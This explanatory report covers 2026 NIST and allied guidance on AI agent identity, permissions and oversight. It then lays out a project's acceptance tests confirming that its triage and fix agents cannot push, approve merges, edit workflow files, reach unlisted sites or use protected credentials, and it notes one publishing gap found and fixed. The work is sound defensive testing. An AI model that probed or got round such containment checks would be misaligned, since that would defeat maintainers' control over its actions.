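Fisher's *Back to the Future* (August 2026) argues for building on existing identity standards. Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI* quotes the post's warning against shared credentials, static tokens, broad access and too many human approvals. According to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, the post also describes a "flight plan" that replaces constant approvals by setting the permitted range of actions in advance.

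*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published in October, sets out ten principles. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that NIST considers guardrails not enough on their own and plans a detailed practice guide.

NIST (2026) also finished its guidelines on protecting access tokens in September. They are mainly for federal agencies and cloud providers, according to Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026). A separate NIST project, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, will adapt the institute's general catalogue of security controls to AI. Its title uses "super intelligence" because a September executive order requires federal agencies to write that instead of "artificial intelligence", so readers may need to search for both terms.

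| Guidance | What it asks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Six agencies' joint guidance | A separate identity for each agent, minimal permissions, credentials issued when needed, human approval of high-impact actions, and logs the agent can't write to | A standard test, or a score that counts as passing |
| NIST's ten principles | Agents traceable to whoever launched them; minimal, temporary and revocable access; a record the agent can't alter | Current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle |
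| NIST's token guidelines | Suitable token lifetimes, revocation, logging, and monitoring of permission changes | Credentials without the type of digital signature it covers, such as ordinary model keys, are outside its main scope |
| NIST's control overlays | Planned controls for single agents and groups of agents | On 20 October, NIST had posted an outline only for predictive AI |
| OWASP's lists | Consideration of common risks when planning defences | Whether a particular project's defences work |

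harbourlog already does much of this, but it falls short of the joint guidance in two ways. The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Sorting issues qualifies, but writing code for twelve published packages is harder to describe as low-risk. They also want an agent to prove its identity afresh before every privileged request, whereas harbourlog's app tokens work for an hour.

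The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) added in July that oversight may include live monitoring and a way to halt an agent. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices for developers of the most advanced models. One is to confirm that containment works before agents resume after an incident. This would also suit harbourlog, which could repeat its refusal tests before restarting an agent.

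### harbourlog's acceptance sheet

The maintainers test each claim about their limits. On the first run, a job without the `release` environment tries to stage all twelve packages. npm rejects eleven attempts and accepts one. The trusted publisher for that one had expired because the package's first release failed, and the maintainer who recreated it by hand left the environment field blank. She rejects the staged version, corrects the entry and publishes a release within two days. On the second run, npm rejects all twelve attempts.

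The agents could not have used this gap, because neither can change a workflow file. But someone who stole a maintainer's GitHub token could have used the gap to put a malicious version of that package in the queue.

Some of harbourlog's rules, such as who approves the fix agent's changes, are only agreements between its two maintainers. No system blocks an action that breaks these rules, so they can't be tested by attempting one. Instead, the maintainers check the logs each month to see whether they have followed the rules.

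The tests involving the twelve packages, the deployment role and the revoked credentials run against the real services. The others use the disposable repository or the test package. The maintainers record the date, the commit and the agent's version with every result.

| Claim | Test | Expected refusal | Evidence kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| The triage agent can't request a fix | Give its write job a proposal that includes `agent-fix` | The write job rejects the label | Job log and the issue's labels |
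| The triage app can't start the fix agent | Apply `agent-fix` with the app's token | The workflow's check stops the agent from starting | Run page |
| The agents' containers hold no stored secrets | Search them for the dummy secrets | The search finds none | Search results |
| The agents can contact only listed addresses | Request a page from a test site the maintainers own | The firewall blocks the request | Firewall log and the site's visitor log |
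| The fix agent can't propose changes to workflow or instruction files | Give its write job a patch that changes one of each | The write job rejects the patch | Job log and list of branches |
| The fix app can't push to main | Push a harmless commit with the app's token | GitHub cites the branch rule | Error message and main's latest commit |
| The fix app can't approve a merge | Use its token to approve a maintainer's pull request, then try to merge it | GitHub still requires a code owner | Error message and review record |
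| Other branches can't use the protected environments | Run jobs from a test branch that declare `release` and `website` | GitHub rejects both jobs | Run page |
| Only the `release` environment can stage packages | Try to stage all twelve from a job without it | npm rejects all twelve attempts | Job log and npm's queue |
| The release job can't make a version public | Try to publish the test package directly, then to approve a staged version | npm refuses both | Job log and the package's public versions |
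| Only the `website` environment can use the deployment role | Request the role from a job without it | AWS denies the request | AWS log |
| The person who starts a release can't approve the website update | Merge a test change, then try to approve the update from the same account | GitHub doesn't accept the approval | Review record |
| The old cloud key and publish token no longer work | Make a harmless request with each | AWS and npm reject them | Error messages |

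With every test passed, the number of credentialed actions that the agents can complete without a maintainer is still zero.
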